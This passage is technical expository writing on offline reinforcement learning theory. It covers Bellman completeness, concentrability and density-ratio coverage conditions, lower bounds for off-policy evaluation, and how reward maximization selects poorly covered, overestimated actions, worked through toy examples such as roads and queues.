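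The regression goes wrong because its target isn't in the class F. The one-step prediction for f assigns the same number to both states, while every candidate except zero assigns twice as much to B as to A. Bellman completeness excludes such cases by requiring that the regression target, T^π f, be in F for every f in F.

Bellman residual minimization needs the same assumption when F also serves as the class G. In the two-state example, it doesn't diverge, and with infinite data it finds w = 0. But it underestimates the mean squared Bellman error of every other candidate by a factor of about 21 (0.016w² instead of 0.34w²), because no g in the class can predict the targets well. A bound on another candidate's error based on that estimate would be less than a quarter of the correct size.

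Adding functions to a class can make it incomplete. In the same example, the class that contains only the zero function is complete. Adding the functions with f(B) = 2f(A) makes the class incomplete, and allowing every function of the two states makes it complete again. Chen and Jiang (2019), in *Information-Theoretic Considerations in Batch Reinforcement Learning*, contrast this with realizability, which adding functions never harms. An analyst whose network seems too small therefore can't assume that the guarantee is more likely to hold for a larger one.

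The structure of some environments guarantees completeness. In a linear Markov decision process, the reward and transition probabilities are linear in known features φ(s,a), with P(s′|s,a) = φ(s,a)·ψ(s′) for some vector ψ(s′). The one-step prediction of any f is then also linear in φ, so the class of linear functions is complete. One can also build a nearly complete class from a list of possible environments. Each round adds the one-step predictions of every function in the class under every environment on the list, and the number of rounds is about the effective horizon. This works without special structure, but only if the true environment is on the list.

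With such a list, an analyst could instead fit the transition probabilities and compute π's value in the fitted model. At each pair, the Bellman error of the resulting value function is at most γV_max times the total difference between the fitted and true next-state probabilities. The change of distribution then applies as before. Chen and Jiang prove that learning through a model in this way needs only realizability, which here means that some candidate must describe the full distribution of next states correctly. This is a much stronger requirement than having one correct value function in a class.

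In practice, completeness holds approximately at best. If the closest function in the class misses a one-step prediction by some root-mean-square amount on the data, the bound on the value error can grow by about √C_π/(1−γ) times that amount. In the road example this factor is 23, so a misfit of 0.1 could add 2.3 to the error, and more data wouldn't reduce that addition.

### Where the coefficient came from

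Chen and Jiang attribute the original definition of the concentrability coefficient to Munos (2003). Munos (2007) and Munos and Szepesvári (2008) used it again to analyze algorithms that search for an optimal policy by repeated regression. The best known of these algorithms is fitted Q iteration. Its regression target uses the next action with the highest estimated value, whereas fitted Q evaluation uses the action that π would take. Fitted Q iteration then outputs π_f, the policy that picks the action with the highest f in each state.

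This explains why the early assumption was so broad. Let T be the one-step prediction with the best-looking next action, and π* an optimal policy. The shortfall of the learned policy satisfies

J(π*) − J(π_f) ≤ (1/(1−γ)) ( E_{d^{π*}}[ T f − f ] + E_{d^{π_f}}[ f − T f ] ).

The data have to cover both the optimal policy and the learned policy. Requiring coverage of the optimal policy is reasonable because the data must contain some information about good behavior. But nobody knows in advance which policy the algorithm will learn, so the theory assumed a bounded ratio for every policy the algorithm might return.

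Later definitions became elaborate, and Chen and Jiang replaced them with a simple one. They call a distribution over state-action pairs admissible if some policy, possibly one that changes from step to step, produces it after some number of steps. Their coefficient C is the largest ratio of any admissible distribution to the data distribution. On the two-state road, C is 104, because a policy that turns off at step 0 takes that action with probability 1 at that step, while its probability in the data is 0.0096. The same policy's occupancy averages over steps, so its ratio is 20.8. Fitted Q evaluation also needs coverage at each step, but only for the policy being evaluated.

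For fitted Q iteration with a complete class, they show that a shortfall of at most ε·V_max requires on the order of

C ln(|F|/δ) / ( ε² (1−γ)⁴ )

transitions. At γ = 0.99, the factor (1−γ)⁻⁴ is a hundred million, so the formula is better read as showing which quantities matter than as a plan for collecting data.

In some environments, no dataset can make C small. If every sequence of actions leads to a different state, a dataset must divide its weight among all those states, and with two actions and 20 steps some policy has a ratio of at least 1,048,576. Assuming a small C for all policies therefore restricts the environment as well as the data. If transitions are low-rank, meaning that next-state probabilities depend on d unknown features, a suitable dataset can keep C below d times the number of actions.

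*Provably Good Batch Reinforcement Learning Without Great Exploration* (2020) argues that the requirement is too strong even for easy tasks. In its example, there are two arms, and the recorded policy mostly pulls the good one. If it does so 99.9% of the time, the coefficient over all policies is 1,000 because of the bad arm, but the coefficient for the policy that always pulls the good arm is 1.001. An algorithm should be able to do well here without precise knowledge of the bad arm. The single-policy coefficient C_π captures this difference and is all the derivation requires for evaluating a fixed policy.

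### Averaging the ratio

The maximum ratio is a crude summary, because one rarely visited junction can determine it. Let w(s,a) again be the ratio d^π(s,a)/d^D(s,a). The average Bellman error under π is the average of w·b_f over the data, and the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|E_{d^π}[ b_f ]| ≤ √( E_{d^D}[w²] · E_{d^D}[b_f²] ).

The second moment E_{d^D}[w²] can thus replace C_π in the bound. It equals the average of w under the new policy's own occupancy, so it can't exceed the maximum of w. *What can online reinforcement learning with function approximation benefit from general coverage conditions* (Liu, Viano and Cevher, 2023) credits this version to Xie and Jiang (2020) and extends it to other powers of the ratio for algorithms that collect their own data.

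Suppose a policy spends 1% of its time in a place where the ratio is 1,000 and the rest where the ratio is about 0.99. The maximum is 1,000 but the second moment is about 11, so using the second moment reduces the required data by a factor of about 91. The gain depends on the policy spending little time in the poorly covered place. For a policy that stays in that place permanently, both measures are 100,000, and on the two-state road both are 20.8. Feature coverage is a further refinement, based on the fact that Bellman errors from a restricted class can't vary arbitrarily between states.

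### Learning the ratio itself

The ratio so far appears only in the analysis, but the variant of importance sampling that weights state-action pairs models it directly. Researchers call this family marginalized importance sampling, and some of its estimators fit a value function without squaring the Bellman error. The telescoping identity can be written as an average over the data:

J_f(π) − J(π) = (1/(1−γ)) E_{d^D}[ w(s,a) ( f(s,a) − r − γ f(s′,π) ) ].

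Because there is no square, a single recorded next state gives an unbiased estimate of the right-hand side for any known w. Since w is unknown, the analyst specifies a class W of candidate weight functions, computes the absolute value of this average for each f and each w in W, and chooses the f whose largest value is smallest. Q^π gives zero for every weight function, so adding wrong weights to W doesn't rule it out. In the road example, the false candidate's error is only 0.19 under a constant weight of 1, but under the correct weights of 0, 20.8 and 20.8 it is 4, which is the actual error in its estimate.

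Two realizability assumptions take the place of completeness, one that F contains Q^π and one that W contains the true ratio. Jiang and Xie give the resulting error as at most, up to a constant,

(V_max B/(1−γ)) √( log(|F||W|/δ) / n ),

where B is the largest value of any weight function in W. Coverage hasn't disappeared from the bound, because B must be at least C_π if W contains the true ratio. The dependence on B is linear here, but normalizing the weights to average one over the data reduces it to a square root.

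The two assumptions also play different roles in constructing an interval for J(π). The analyst can keep every f in F whose largest weighted error is within the range that sampling noise allows, and report the lowest and highest J_f(π) among them. If F contains Q^π, this interval contains J(π) with the stated probability, even if W lacks the true ratio. Having the true ratio in W makes the interval narrow. A failure of coverage would therefore show up as a wide interval, but if F omits Q^π, the interval could be narrow and exclude J(π).

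Reversing the roles of the two functions gives back the search for balanced weights from 2018. For a test function f from F, the balance condition on w is

(1−γ) E[ f(s_0,π) ] + E_{d^D}[ w(s,a) ( γ f(s′,π) − f(s,a) ) ] = 0.

This equation contains no reward, so an analyst with demonstrations could estimate the ratio from states, actions and next states alone, and use the same weights for any reward function whose value function under π is in F. The weights would still not provide the missing rewards.

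Q^π exists for every policy and dataset, but the ratio is infinite at any pair that π visits and the data never contain. Huang and colleagues showed in 2023 that one can always estimate a clipped version of the ratio, which caps the weights. Like Bellman residual minimization, these methods have to optimize two functions against each other. This is manageable for some kernel-based classes but difficult with neural networks, and Jiang and Xie cite it as a reason practitioners seldom use these methods.

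### When the ratio is unbounded but rarely large

In an unbounded state space, even simple changes of policy can make the maximum ratio infinite. Mehrabi and Wager (2024), in *Off-Policy Evaluation in Markov Decision Processes under Weak Distributional Overlap*, give a queue as an example. In the standard model of a single-server queue, a recorded policy that keeps the server busy half of the time has a long-run probability of 0.5 × 0.5^s of having s customers. A new policy that attracts more customers and keeps the server busy 60% of the time has probability 0.4 × 0.6^s. The ratio of the new probability to the recorded one is 0.8 × 1.2^s, which grows without limit. It is about 31 at 20 customers, but the recorded queue reaches that length only about once in a million observations. The second moment of the ratio is therefore only 1.14, and by that measure the data cover the new policy almost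 perfectly.

If the new policy keeps the server busy 75% of the time, the ratio at queue length s is 0.5 × 1.5^s, and its second moment is infinite. The second moment becomes infinite at a load of about 71%, where the squared ratio starts to grow faster with queue length than the probability of that length in the data shrinks.

Mehrabi and Wager describe such cases by how often the ratio of state distributions, ω(s), is large. Their condition, weak overlap with parameter δ_w, bounds the probability under the data that ω exceeds y by a constant times y^{−(1+δ_w)}. A larger δ_w means that extreme ratios are rarer, and the second moment of ω is finite whenever δ_w is above 1. For the queue at 75%, δ_w is about 0.71.

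Their estimator starts from a fitted value function and subtracts an estimate of its average Bellman error under the new policy, which is exactly the correction needed by the telescoping identity. It estimates that average by weighting each recorded transition by the fitted state ratio times the one-step action ratio. This is a doubly robust estimator, meaning it is correct on average if either the value function or the ratio is exact. Their only change is to cap the state ratio at a level τ that rises with the length T of the recorded trajectory. Capping a few extreme weights introduces some bias but removes much of the variance. In their simulations, appropriate capping made a large difference when the ratio was sometimes large.

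With δ_w above 1 and a cap of at least order √T, the mean squared error falls like 1/T, as it does with a bounded ratio. Under further conditions the estimate is approximately normal, with the smallest variance that theory allows, and ordinary confidence intervals become valid for long trajectories. With δ_w between 0 and 1, the best cap in their analysis is of order T^{1/(1+δ_w)} and the mean squared error falls like

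T^{−2δ_w/(1+δ_w)}.

For a ratio with δ_w = 0.71, halving the typical error takes about 5.3 times as much data, instead of the usual 4 times. These rates also require good estimates of the value function and the ratio. The errors of these two estimates are multiplied together, so it is enough for each to shrink like T^{−1/4} to reach the usual rate.

An analyst rarely knows δ_w, but Mehrabi and Wager show that one can derive it from two simpler quantities. Suppose no action is more than e^ζ times as likely under the new policy as under the recorded one, and that each step of either policy shrinks the difference between any two starting distributions by a factor of at least e^{−1/t_0}. A small t_0 means that the system soon forgets where it started. Starting from the data distribution and following the new policy for k steps can make a rare event at most e^{ζk} times more likely, and by then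 the distribution is within e^{−k/t_0} of the new policy's long-run distribution. Balancing the two effects gives weak overlap with

δ_w = 1/(ζ t_0).

With t_0 = 5 and action ratios of at most 1.1, δ_w is 2.1 and the usual rate applies. If the action ratios can reach 2, δ_w falls to 0.29, and halving the typical error takes about 22 times as much data. Hu and Wager had already proved in 2023 that no estimator can improve on this slower rate for all such systems.

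These results require conditions that human demonstrations seldom meet. The analyst has to know the recorded policy's action probabilities, and the one-step ratios have to be bounded, which excludes a driver who always takes one turn where the new policy takes another. Weak overlap allows the ratio to be very large, but only at states the data can contain, so capping the weights doesn't help with states the demonstrator never reaches.

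## What can be known about states the data do not reach?

Records give no direct information about a state they never contain, and a short argument shows how much this limits any estimate. Suppose two environments have the same rewards and transitions wherever the data go but differ elsewhere. A policy π is worth J_1 in the first and J_2 in the second, and the difference J_2 − J_1 is Δ. The demonstrator produces the same distribution of records in both. The output of an estimation method depends only on the records, so it has the same distribution in both as well. Every number Ĵ satisfies

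|Ĵ − J_1| + |Ĵ − J_2| ≥ Δ,

and the average error is therefore at least Δ/2 in one of the two environments. No method and no amount of data can avoid this.

On the two-state road, suppose the demonstrator never turns off, the turn gives no reward, and the side street gives a reward of either 0 or 1 per step. With γ = 0.8, the policy that turns off at once has a value of either 0 or 4. An estimate of 2 is off by 2 in both cases, and any other estimate is off by more in one of them. More trips along the main road wouldn't reduce this worst-case error, because they provide no data on the side street's reward.

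Because the datasets have the same distribution in both environments, an interval that contains the true value with probability at least 95% in each environment contains both J_1 and J_2 with probability at least 90%. Whenever it contains both, it is at least Δ wide. Similarly, if the side street gives no reward, a valid 95% lower bound L is at most 0 in at least 95% of datasets. L is at most 0 just as often when the street gives a reward of 1 per step, although the policy's value is then 4. An analyst can certify a higher value only with an assumption that rules out the worse environment.

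The size of Δ depends on how soon the policy leaves the record. Let T be the first step at which π takes a state-action pair that the data never contain. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and nothing restricts what happens from then on, all later rewards could be 0 or all could be 1, so

Δ = E[γ^T] / (1−γ),

where γ^T counts as zero if the policy never leaves the record. With γ = 0.8, Δ is 5 for a policy that leaves at step 0, which is the entire range of possible values. For a policy that leaves at step 10, it is about 0.54. A policy that leaves the record only once can still have a large Δ, because the analyst doesn't know where the unrecorded action leads.

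### Rarely visited states

If a state appears in the data only rarely, an analyst can still tell the two environments apart with enough records. Jia, Rakhlin and colleagues (2024), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, give the simplest case, in which one state has a reward of either +1 or −1 and all others have a reward of 0. A single visit shows which reward the state has, but if the state makes up 1/C of the data, the first visit takes C records on average. With C = 1,000, a dataset of 1,000 records has a 37% chance of missing the state, and reducing that chance to 5% takes about 3,000 records.

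Noisy rewards require more visits. Suppose that a policy spends all its time in a region with a share of 1/C of the data, and each visit there pays +1 or −1 at random. The average payment is 0 in one environment and ε in the other. Telling the two apart is like telling a fair coin from a slightly biased one, which takes on the order of 1/ε² flips, a standard result that Wang, Foster and Kakade (2020) also use in *What are the Statistical Limits of Offline RL with Linear Function Approximation?* Since each visit takes C records on average, the analyst needs on the order of

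C / ε²

records. For C = 1,000 and ε = 0.1, this is 100,000. The constant matters in practice, because being right nine times out of ten takes about 660 visits rather than 100. The accuracy ε here refers to the average reward per step, and the corresponding error in J(π) is larger by a factor of 1/(1−γ).

The error bound for value functions depends on C_π and on the accuracy in the same way, and no algorithm can improve either dependence in general.

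Evaluating a policy that spends only a share m of its time in the region takes less data. If the ratio there is again C, the region's share of the data is m/C. Estimating the policy's average reward to within ε requires knowing the region's reward only to within ε/m, which takes about (m/ε)² visits and therefore mC/ε² records. With m = 0.01, C = 1,000 and ε = 0.001, this is 10 million records, compared with a billion for a policy that never leaves the region. The region contributes mC to the second moment of the ratio, so the second moment describes the problem's difficulty better than the maximum does.

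### Carrying information across states

These arguments treat each state as unrelated to the others. If the analyst knows that the value function belongs to a class F, data from one state can provide information about another. The derivation of the error bound used C_π only to compare the squared Bellman error under the policy with the squared Bellman error on the data. Jiang and Xie therefore replace it with the largest value this comparison can take within the class:

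max over f in F of E_{d^π}[ b_f² ] / E_{d^D}[ b_f² ].

This coefficient measures feature coverage, and it can't exceed C_π. It has a simple upper bound when F consists of linear functions of a feature vector φ(s,a) and satisfies Bellman completeness, the assumption that one-step predictions stay in the class. Then b_f is a difference of two linear functions, so it is linear too, and the coefficient is at most

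max over u of (uᵀ Σ_π u) / (uᵀ Σ_D u),

where Σ_π is the average of φφᵀ under the policy, Σ_D is the same average under the data, and u ranges over all directions in feature space. The data no longer have to contain the states that π visits, only the feature directions that those states use. If every state-action pair has its own feature, the formula gives C_π again.

In the simplest case, the value is proportional to a single numerical feature x. Suppose half the data come from x = 1 and half from x = 2, and the policy is always at x = 3. The average of x² is (1 + 4)/2 = 2.5 in the data and 9 under the policy, so the feature ratio is 9/2.5 = 3.6. The density ratio is infinite because the data never contain x = 3. If the fitted line has a root-mean-square error of 0.1 on the data, its error at x = 3 is about 0.19.

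The ratio depends on how flexible the class is. If the line can also have an unknown intercept, the features are 1 and x, and the ratio rises from 3.6 to 10 at x = 3 and from 40 to 290 at x = 10. If all the data came from x = 1, they would determine the slope of a line through the origin but not the slope of a line with an unknown intercept, so with an intercept the ratio at x = 3 would be infinite.

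All of this depends on the value being linear as far as x = 3. If the true function bends downward just beyond x = 2, data from x = 1 and x = 2 cannot reveal the bend, however much is collected. The two-environment argument still applies to the straight function and the bent one, but the analyst has ruled out the bent one by assumption. A weaker assumption gives a wider interval. Suppose the analyst knows from the data that the value is 1 at x = 1 and 2 at x = 2, and assumes only that it changes by at most 1 per unit of x. The value at x = 3 could then be anywhere from 1 to 3, whereas linearity gives exactly 3.

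Jiang and Xie also give a smaller coefficient for an analyst who needs only J(π). Because the telescoping identity involves the average Bellman error, errors at different states can cancel, and the data have to cover only the policy's average feature vector. The coefficient is then at most

E_{d^π}[φ]ᵀ Σ_D^{−1} E_{d^π}[φ].

A policy that spends half its time at x = 3 and half at x = −1 has an average feature of 1. In the example without an intercept, the coefficient based on this average is 1/2.5 = 0.4, while the coefficient based on squared errors is 2.

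The linear formulas can be badly misleading if completeness fails. Suppose that a road A leads to a street B and pays nothing, and B leads back to itself and pays r per step. With γ = 0.8, B is worth 5r and A is worth 4r. Give A the feature 0.8 and B the feature 1. The true values are then proportional to the feature whatever r is, so the class is realizable. A trip that starts at A spends 20% of its discounted time there and 80% at B. If the data contain only A, the linear formula gives

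(0.2 × 0.64 + 0.8 × 1) / 0.64 = 1.45,

which suggests nearly perfect coverage. Yet the record contains no information about r. A candidate that assigns θ to B assigns 0.8θ to A, and this equals its one-step prediction at A for every θ. All candidates therefore have zero Bellman error on the data, while at B the error is 0.2θ − r. The original coefficient, which uses Bellman errors directly, is infinite.

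Foster, Krishnamurthy and colleagues (2021), in *Offline Reinforcement Learning*, credit Amortila and colleagues (2020) with showing that such failures can occur with only two states. Feature coverage holds in that example too, but an algorithm can't find the best policy even from infinitely many samples.

### Errors that grow at every step

Wang and colleagues asked whether realizability and good feature coverage are enough when the problem has a finite number of steps, H. They made both assumptions very strong. The value function of every policy, not just the evaluated one, is linear in d known features. The feature vectors have length at most 1, and the data at each step cover all directions equally, with the smallest eigenvalue of Σ_D equal to 1/d, the largest value possible. The linear formula then gives a ratio of at most d for every policy. For H = 1, ordinary least squares works well,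 with a squared error in the coefficients of order d/n. For longer problems, they prove that any algorithm needs on the order of at least

(d/2)^H

samples to estimate the value of a policy to within a constant error with probability 0.9.

Their construction has d/2 ordinary states at each step and one special state that never appears in the data. With eight features, there are four ordinary states. Linearity makes the special state's value half the sum of their values under the first action. All four have the same value, so the special state's value is twice that of each ordinary state. Taking the first action in an ordinary state gives no reward and leads to the special state at the next step. An ordinary state's value therefore equals the value of the special state at the next step, which is twice the value of an ordinary state at that step.

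With 20 steps, these doublings multiply to about a million. In one environment, the ordinary states at the last step give a reward of +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the policy, which starts in the special state, has value 0. In the other, the average reward in those ordinary states is about one millionth, and the policy has value 1. The special states' rewards also differ between the two environments, but the data never contain those states. The analyst therefore has to detect an average reward of one millionth from the ±1 rewards at the last step, which takes about 4^20, or 1.1 trillion, records.

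Linearity does provide information about the unrecorded states here, since the analyst would find the right value with unlimited data. But the error doubles at each step. Wang and colleagues point out that repeated least-squares regression gives an unbiased estimate in this setting, but its variance grows exponentially with the horizon. Importance sampling was also unbiased, with variance that grew exponentially.

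They also show when regression succeeds without completeness. For each step h, they compare the features that the data and π lead to at step h+1 with the features in the data at step h+1. If this ratio is at most C_h, their bound on the squared error is proportional to the product of all the C_h. The product stays moderate over a long horizon only if nearly all the ratios are close to 1. Under Bellman completeness, the product disappears from the bound, and regression succeeds with a number of samples polynomial in the horizon and the number of features.

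The data in this construction are spread over states by design rather than produced by running a policy. Wang and colleagues prove another exponential bound for data that come from a policy, under a weaker version of realizability. They have to weaken an assumption because an analyst can always evaluate the recorded policy itself.

### When the density ratio is finite

In Wang and colleagues' example, the data include none of the special states, so C_π is infinite. The example therefore left open Chen and Jiang's 2019 conjecture that realizability is insufficient even if the concentrability coefficient is small for every policy. Foster and colleagues later proved the conjecture.

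The environments fall into two families, and in both the only real decision is at the start. Action 1 leads to a state W whose reward the analyst knows. Action 2 leads to one of many intermediate states, chosen at random from a hidden subset called the planted states. Planted states lead to X, which gives a reward of 1 at every step forever, or to Y, which gives no reward. No policy can reach the other intermediate states, which lead to Z or Y. The data contain all the intermediate states in equal proportions, along with W, X and Y, but no records that start in Z.

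| | First family | Second family |
|---|---|---|
| Share of intermediate states that are planted | 1/2 | 1/4 |
| Chance that a planted state leads to X | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| Chance that an unplanted state leads to Z | 3/4 | 1/2 |
| Reward per step at Z | 1/3 | 1 |
| Shares of recorded moves to X, Y and Z | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 | 1/8, 1/2, 3/8 |
| Value of action 2 at γ = 0.8 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

Action 1 is worth 1.2 in both families, so the best decision depends on the family. The overall shares of moves to X, Y and Z are also the same in both. A move to X shows that a state is planted and a move to Z shows that it isn't, but a move to Y could come from either kind. To learn how often planted states lead to X, the analyst needs repeated visits to the same state. With a million intermediate states and 500 recorded visits to them, the chance that any state appears twice is only about 12%. The value function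 doesn't help identify the planted states, because all intermediate states have the same value.

The other assumptions are favorable. There are two actions, the class contains only two functions and includes the value function of every policy, and no policy's distribution at any step exceeds 16 times the data distribution. Even so, any algorithm that uses fewer than a constant times S^{1/3} samples, where S is the number of states, returns a policy whose shortfall is a constant fraction of 1/(1−γ) in some environment. The result extends to policy evaluation. Since S can be arbitrarily large, no sample size that depends only on the coefficient, the horizon and the size of the class is always enough.

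This differs from the two-environment argument at the start, where even infinite data don't help. With finitely many states and a finite coefficient for every policy, enough data always determine the answer, but the amount needed can depend on the number of states.

The difficulty comes from having too much in the data, which Foster and colleagues call over-coverage. If the data contained only the planted states, the share of moves to X would give the answer immediately. Demonstrations can't have over-coverage in this form, because a demonstrator never visits unreachable states.

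Their second theorem removes the unreachable states. The data are now a mixture of distributions that policies produce at particular steps, and the class again contains two functions, including every policy's value function. With an all-policy coefficient of at most C, where C is at least 64, any algorithm needs on the order of at least the smallest of

S^{1/3}/(log S)², 2^{C/32} and 2^{1/(1−γ)}

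samples. This matters mainly for long horizons and large coefficients. At γ = 0.8 the last term is only 32, whereas at γ = 0.99 it is 2^100. Jia and colleagues object that the record in this construction contains only the first two steps of each episode, and that the argument depends on hiding the later ones. Ordinary demonstrations include those steps.

### States that the value function cannot separate

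Jia and colleagues looked for the quantity that determines how much data evaluation needs when the analyst assumes only realizability. Suppose every candidate function in F assigns the same values to two states. In a large environment, a given state rarely appears twice in the data, so the analyst can't learn the two states' transitions separately either. In the worst case, the analyst can do no better than group the states together and pool their transitions. The pooled data define a simplified environment, in which the evaluated policy can appear to go to different states than it really does. The aggregated concentrability coefficient is the largest ratio of the policy's probability of reaching a collection of groups in this simplified environment to the probability of those groups, with the policy's action, in the data. Only collections that the policy reaches with a total probability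 of at least ε count.

The example has three kinds of states at each of H steps. For H = 20, a trip starts in state 1 with probability 0.475, in state 2 with probability 0.025 and in state 3 otherwise. The evaluated policy always takes an action that moves a trip from state 1 to state 2 and from state 2 to state 3, where it stays, so every trip is in state 3 by the third step. The recorded policy takes this action once in 400 steps on average. Its usual action keeps a trip in state 1 or 2 with probability ½ and otherwise moves it to state 3.

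Now suppose the class can't separate states 1 and 2. Most pooled records of the policy's action in this group come from state 1, which is initially 19 times as common as state 2. The action leads from state 1 to state 2, so those trips stay in the group. In the pooled data, the action therefore appears to keep a trip in the group with probability 0.95 at first and about 0.87 toward the end. In the simplified environment, the policy is still in the group at step 20 with probability 0.086, although in reality it left long before.

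The recorded policy is almost never in the group at step 20, and when it is, it rarely takes the evaluated policy's action. This makes the aggregated coefficient far larger than the ordinary one.

| Steps | Ordinary coefficient C_π | Aggregated coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | about 14,000 | about 34 million |
| 40 | about 119,000 | about 130 trillion |

In this example, the ordinary coefficient for all policies grows like H³, while the aggregated one grows exponentially. Jia and colleagues prove that for any such environment and grouping, one can construct a set of evaluation problems with nearly the same all-policy coefficient and only two candidate functions. In these problems, each of the three states stands for a very large number of distinct observed states. To reach accuracy ε on these problems, every algorithm needs a number of samples at least on the order of the aggregated coefficient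 divided by ε, ignoring logarithms. For the example, the theorem gives an exponential lower bound for ε up to 1/15, even though the data at every step come from a single recorded policy.

This first result assumes that the data consist of separate transitions. Whole trajectories would identify the environment, because they show where a trip goes after two consecutive actions. To remove this information, Jia and colleagues replace each step with K copies. In all but the last copy, one action leaves the state unchanged and the other replaces it with a fresh draw from the data distribution for that step. The recorded policy picks between them at random, so with K = 11 the chance that a trip avoids every fresh draw is about one in a thousand. After a fresh draw, the earlier part of the trajectory carries no information about the current state. The evaluated policy always leaves the state unchanged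 in these copies, so its value stays the same.

The resulting theorem applies to data consisting of whole trajectories, with rewards, recorded from one policy. The function class has two members and contains the evaluated policy's value function, and the all-policy coefficient is of order H⁵. In some of these problems, any algorithm that estimates the value to within ε/(16H), for ε up to 1/15, needs a number of trajectories exponential in H. This accuracy requirement is stricter than the one for separate transitions, by a factor that grows with the horizon. The theorem is a worst-case result about evaluating a policy, not about finding a good one. In their preprint, Jia and colleagues leave open whether trajectories help in more typical environments.

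Grouping states can also help. If the candidate functions don't distinguish between any of the states at a given step, the aggregated coefficient can be as low as 1, however large the ordinary coefficient is. Jia and colleagues also adapt an algorithm by Xie and Jiang (2021) that compares candidate functions in pairs and groups the states to which both functions in a pair assign nearly the same values. It evaluates a policy to within order ε using on the order of

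C̄ H⁶ log(|F|/δ) / ε⁴

samples, where C̄ is the largest aggregated coefficient over all pairs. The aggregated coefficient therefore appears in both the upper and the lower bound, but the two are far apart in other respects. For H = 20 and ε = 0.1, H⁶/ε⁴ is already 640 billion.

### Assumptions that remove the exponential cost

Bellman completeness is the usual remedy, and it doesn't have to hold exactly. Jia and colleagues cite a result by Zanette (2023) that limited incompleteness still allows evaluation from a polynomial number of samples, provided the ordinary coefficient is bounded. Another remedy is a class of weight functions that contains the true density ratio. Foster and colleagues note that such a class may have to be very large if the analyst has no prior knowledge of the ratio, as their example shows.

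Xie and Jiang showed in 2021 that realizability is enough under a stronger kind of coverage, called pushforward concentrability. It requires P(s′|s,a)/d^D(s′) ≤ C for every possible transition, where d^D(s′) is the share of the data that comes from s′. The environments of Foster and colleagues violate this because Z, though no policy can reach it, is a possible next state and none of the data comes from it. The condition is restrictive when transitions are deterministic. Each next state then has probability 1, so its share of the data must be at least 1/C, and there can be at most C such states. If C is 1,000, a road network where each turn always leads to the same junction could have at most 1,000 junctions.

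Deterministic transitions make the problem easier in another way, because the squared error contains no transition noise to subtract. Foster and colleagues note that minimizing the Bellman error then works under realizability and a bounded ordinary concentrability coefficient, without completeness. Wang and colleagues' example is also deterministic, but it remains hard because its coefficient is infinite.

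Evaluation is harder without a value-function class. Jia and colleagues prove that it can then be intractable even when the data contain whole trajectories and pushforward concentrability is bounded. Bounded pushforward concentrability also keeps the aggregated concentrability coefficient bounded for every grouping of states.

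## Why does a reward-maximizing policy tend to leave the data?

The bounds so far hold for any fixed policy, however it was chosen. In practice, the policy often comes from a search for high reward, which tends to raise the concentrability coefficient C_π for two reasons. First, demonstrators vary their actions, while a reward-maximizing policy can repeat the best action every time, which concentrates its occupancy on a small part of the record. This happens even if the analyst knows the rewards and transitions exactly. Second, when the analyst has to estimate them, the search favors actions whose estimates are too high, and these tend to have few or no records.

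### Concentration on one way of acting

A policy's value is an average of rewards weighted by its occupancy, so it is linear in the occupancy. A randomized policy's occupancy is a mixture of the occupancies of deterministic policies, which take one fixed action in each state. The randomized policy's value is therefore the same mixture of their values. Since an average can't exceed its largest member, at least one deterministic policy does as well or better. Chen and Jiang use a stronger standard fact, that some deterministic policy is best from every starting state at once.

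The two-state road has only two deterministic policies, staying forever and turning off immediately. The demonstrator, who turns off with probability 0.01 at each step, has the same occupancy as a mixture with weight 0.952 on staying and 0.048 on turning. A maximizer puts all the weight on whichever is worth more, so C_π is 1/0.952, or 1.05, if it stays and 1/0.048, or 20.8, if it turns. In general, a policy with weight λ in the demonstrator's mixture has a coefficient of at most 1/λ, because the data distribution is at least λ times the policy's occupancy at every state-action pair.

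The weight can become very small over many steps. Suppose a trip has 20 junctions, every sequence of turns leads to a different place, and the demonstrator takes the best turn at each junction with probability 0.7. The full best path appears in 0.7^20, or about 0.08%, of demonstrations. The optimal policy follows it every time, so its coefficient is about 1,250. A record of 10,000 trips would contain the path about eight times.

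| Chance of the best action at each step | Share of trips with the full best path | C_π of the optimal policy |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.0001% | 1,048,576 |
| 70% | 0.08% | 1,253 |
| 90% | 12% | 8.2 |
| 95% | 36% | 2.8 |
| 99% | 82% | 1.2 |

The ratio reaches its maximum only at the last junction. Averaged over the policy's own 20 steps without discounting, the ratio for the 70% demonstrator is about 209, which is still a large multiplier on the required data.

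The branching matters more than the demonstrator's variability. If both turns at every junction led to the same next junction, the ratio would be 1/0.7, or 1.43, at every step, because a trip with a wrong turn at step 3 would still provide a useful record at step 4. Concentration makes the ratio grow from step to step only where early choices determine which states come later.

As long as the demonstrator sometimes takes each of the best actions, every ratio is finite, and a policy that concentrates on those actions stays within the data, though in a sparse part of it. A reward-maximizing policy also doesn't have to concentrate on one route. If two routes are equally good, any mixture of them is optimal. An objective that adds a bonus for randomness makes the best policy random, and a cap on how many trips may cross a certain bridge can force the policy to mix two routes.

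### Selection of overestimates

Suppose the taxi company has records of 10,000 trips between the same two places. In 9,000 of them the driver took the main road, which gets the passenger there on time with probability 0.8. The other 1,000 trips are spread over 100 side roads, with 10 trips on each, and every side road has a 0.5 probability of getting the passenger there on time. The company calculates the fraction of recorded trips on each road that were on time and chooses the road with the highest fraction.

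Each measured rate is an unbiased estimate. But a given side road has at least nine successes in ten trips with probability 11/1,024, or about 1.1%, so with 100 side roads there is a 66% chance that at least one does. The company then takes a side road, because the main road's measured rate is almost certainly close to 0.8. Eight successes are also enough about half the time, when the main road's measured rate falls just below 0.8. In total, the company picks a side road with probability about 83%.

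The best measured rate among the side roads is 0.875 on average, although every side road has a true rate of 0.5. The policy the company chooses has a true success rate of about 55% on average, compared with the 77% that the drivers in the record achieved without any optimization. The coefficient C_π is 1.1 for always taking the main road and 1,000 for always taking any one side road, so the search has most likely produced a policy that the data cover about 900 times less well than always taking the main road.

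Jiang and Xie describe the same failure for a choice among several options with random rewards. A poor option with few samples can look best by chance, even when the data include many samples of a good one. This failure requires many options with few records each. If the 1,000 side trips covered 10 roads with 100 trips each, the chance that any of those roads matched the main road would be far below one in a million. If they covered 1,000 roads with one trip each, about half of the roads would have a perfect record.

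A company that could keep experimenting would soon correct the mistake. After nine successes in ten trips, another 20 trips on the same road would typically bring 10 successes and lower the measured rate to 19/30, or 0.63. Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2018), in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*, contrast learning with and without new data for reinforcement learning in general. When an algorithm collects its own data, an overestimate leads it to gather records where it has few, which can even be useful. When the data are fixed, the overestimate remains because no new records can correct it.

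### How one overestimate spreads

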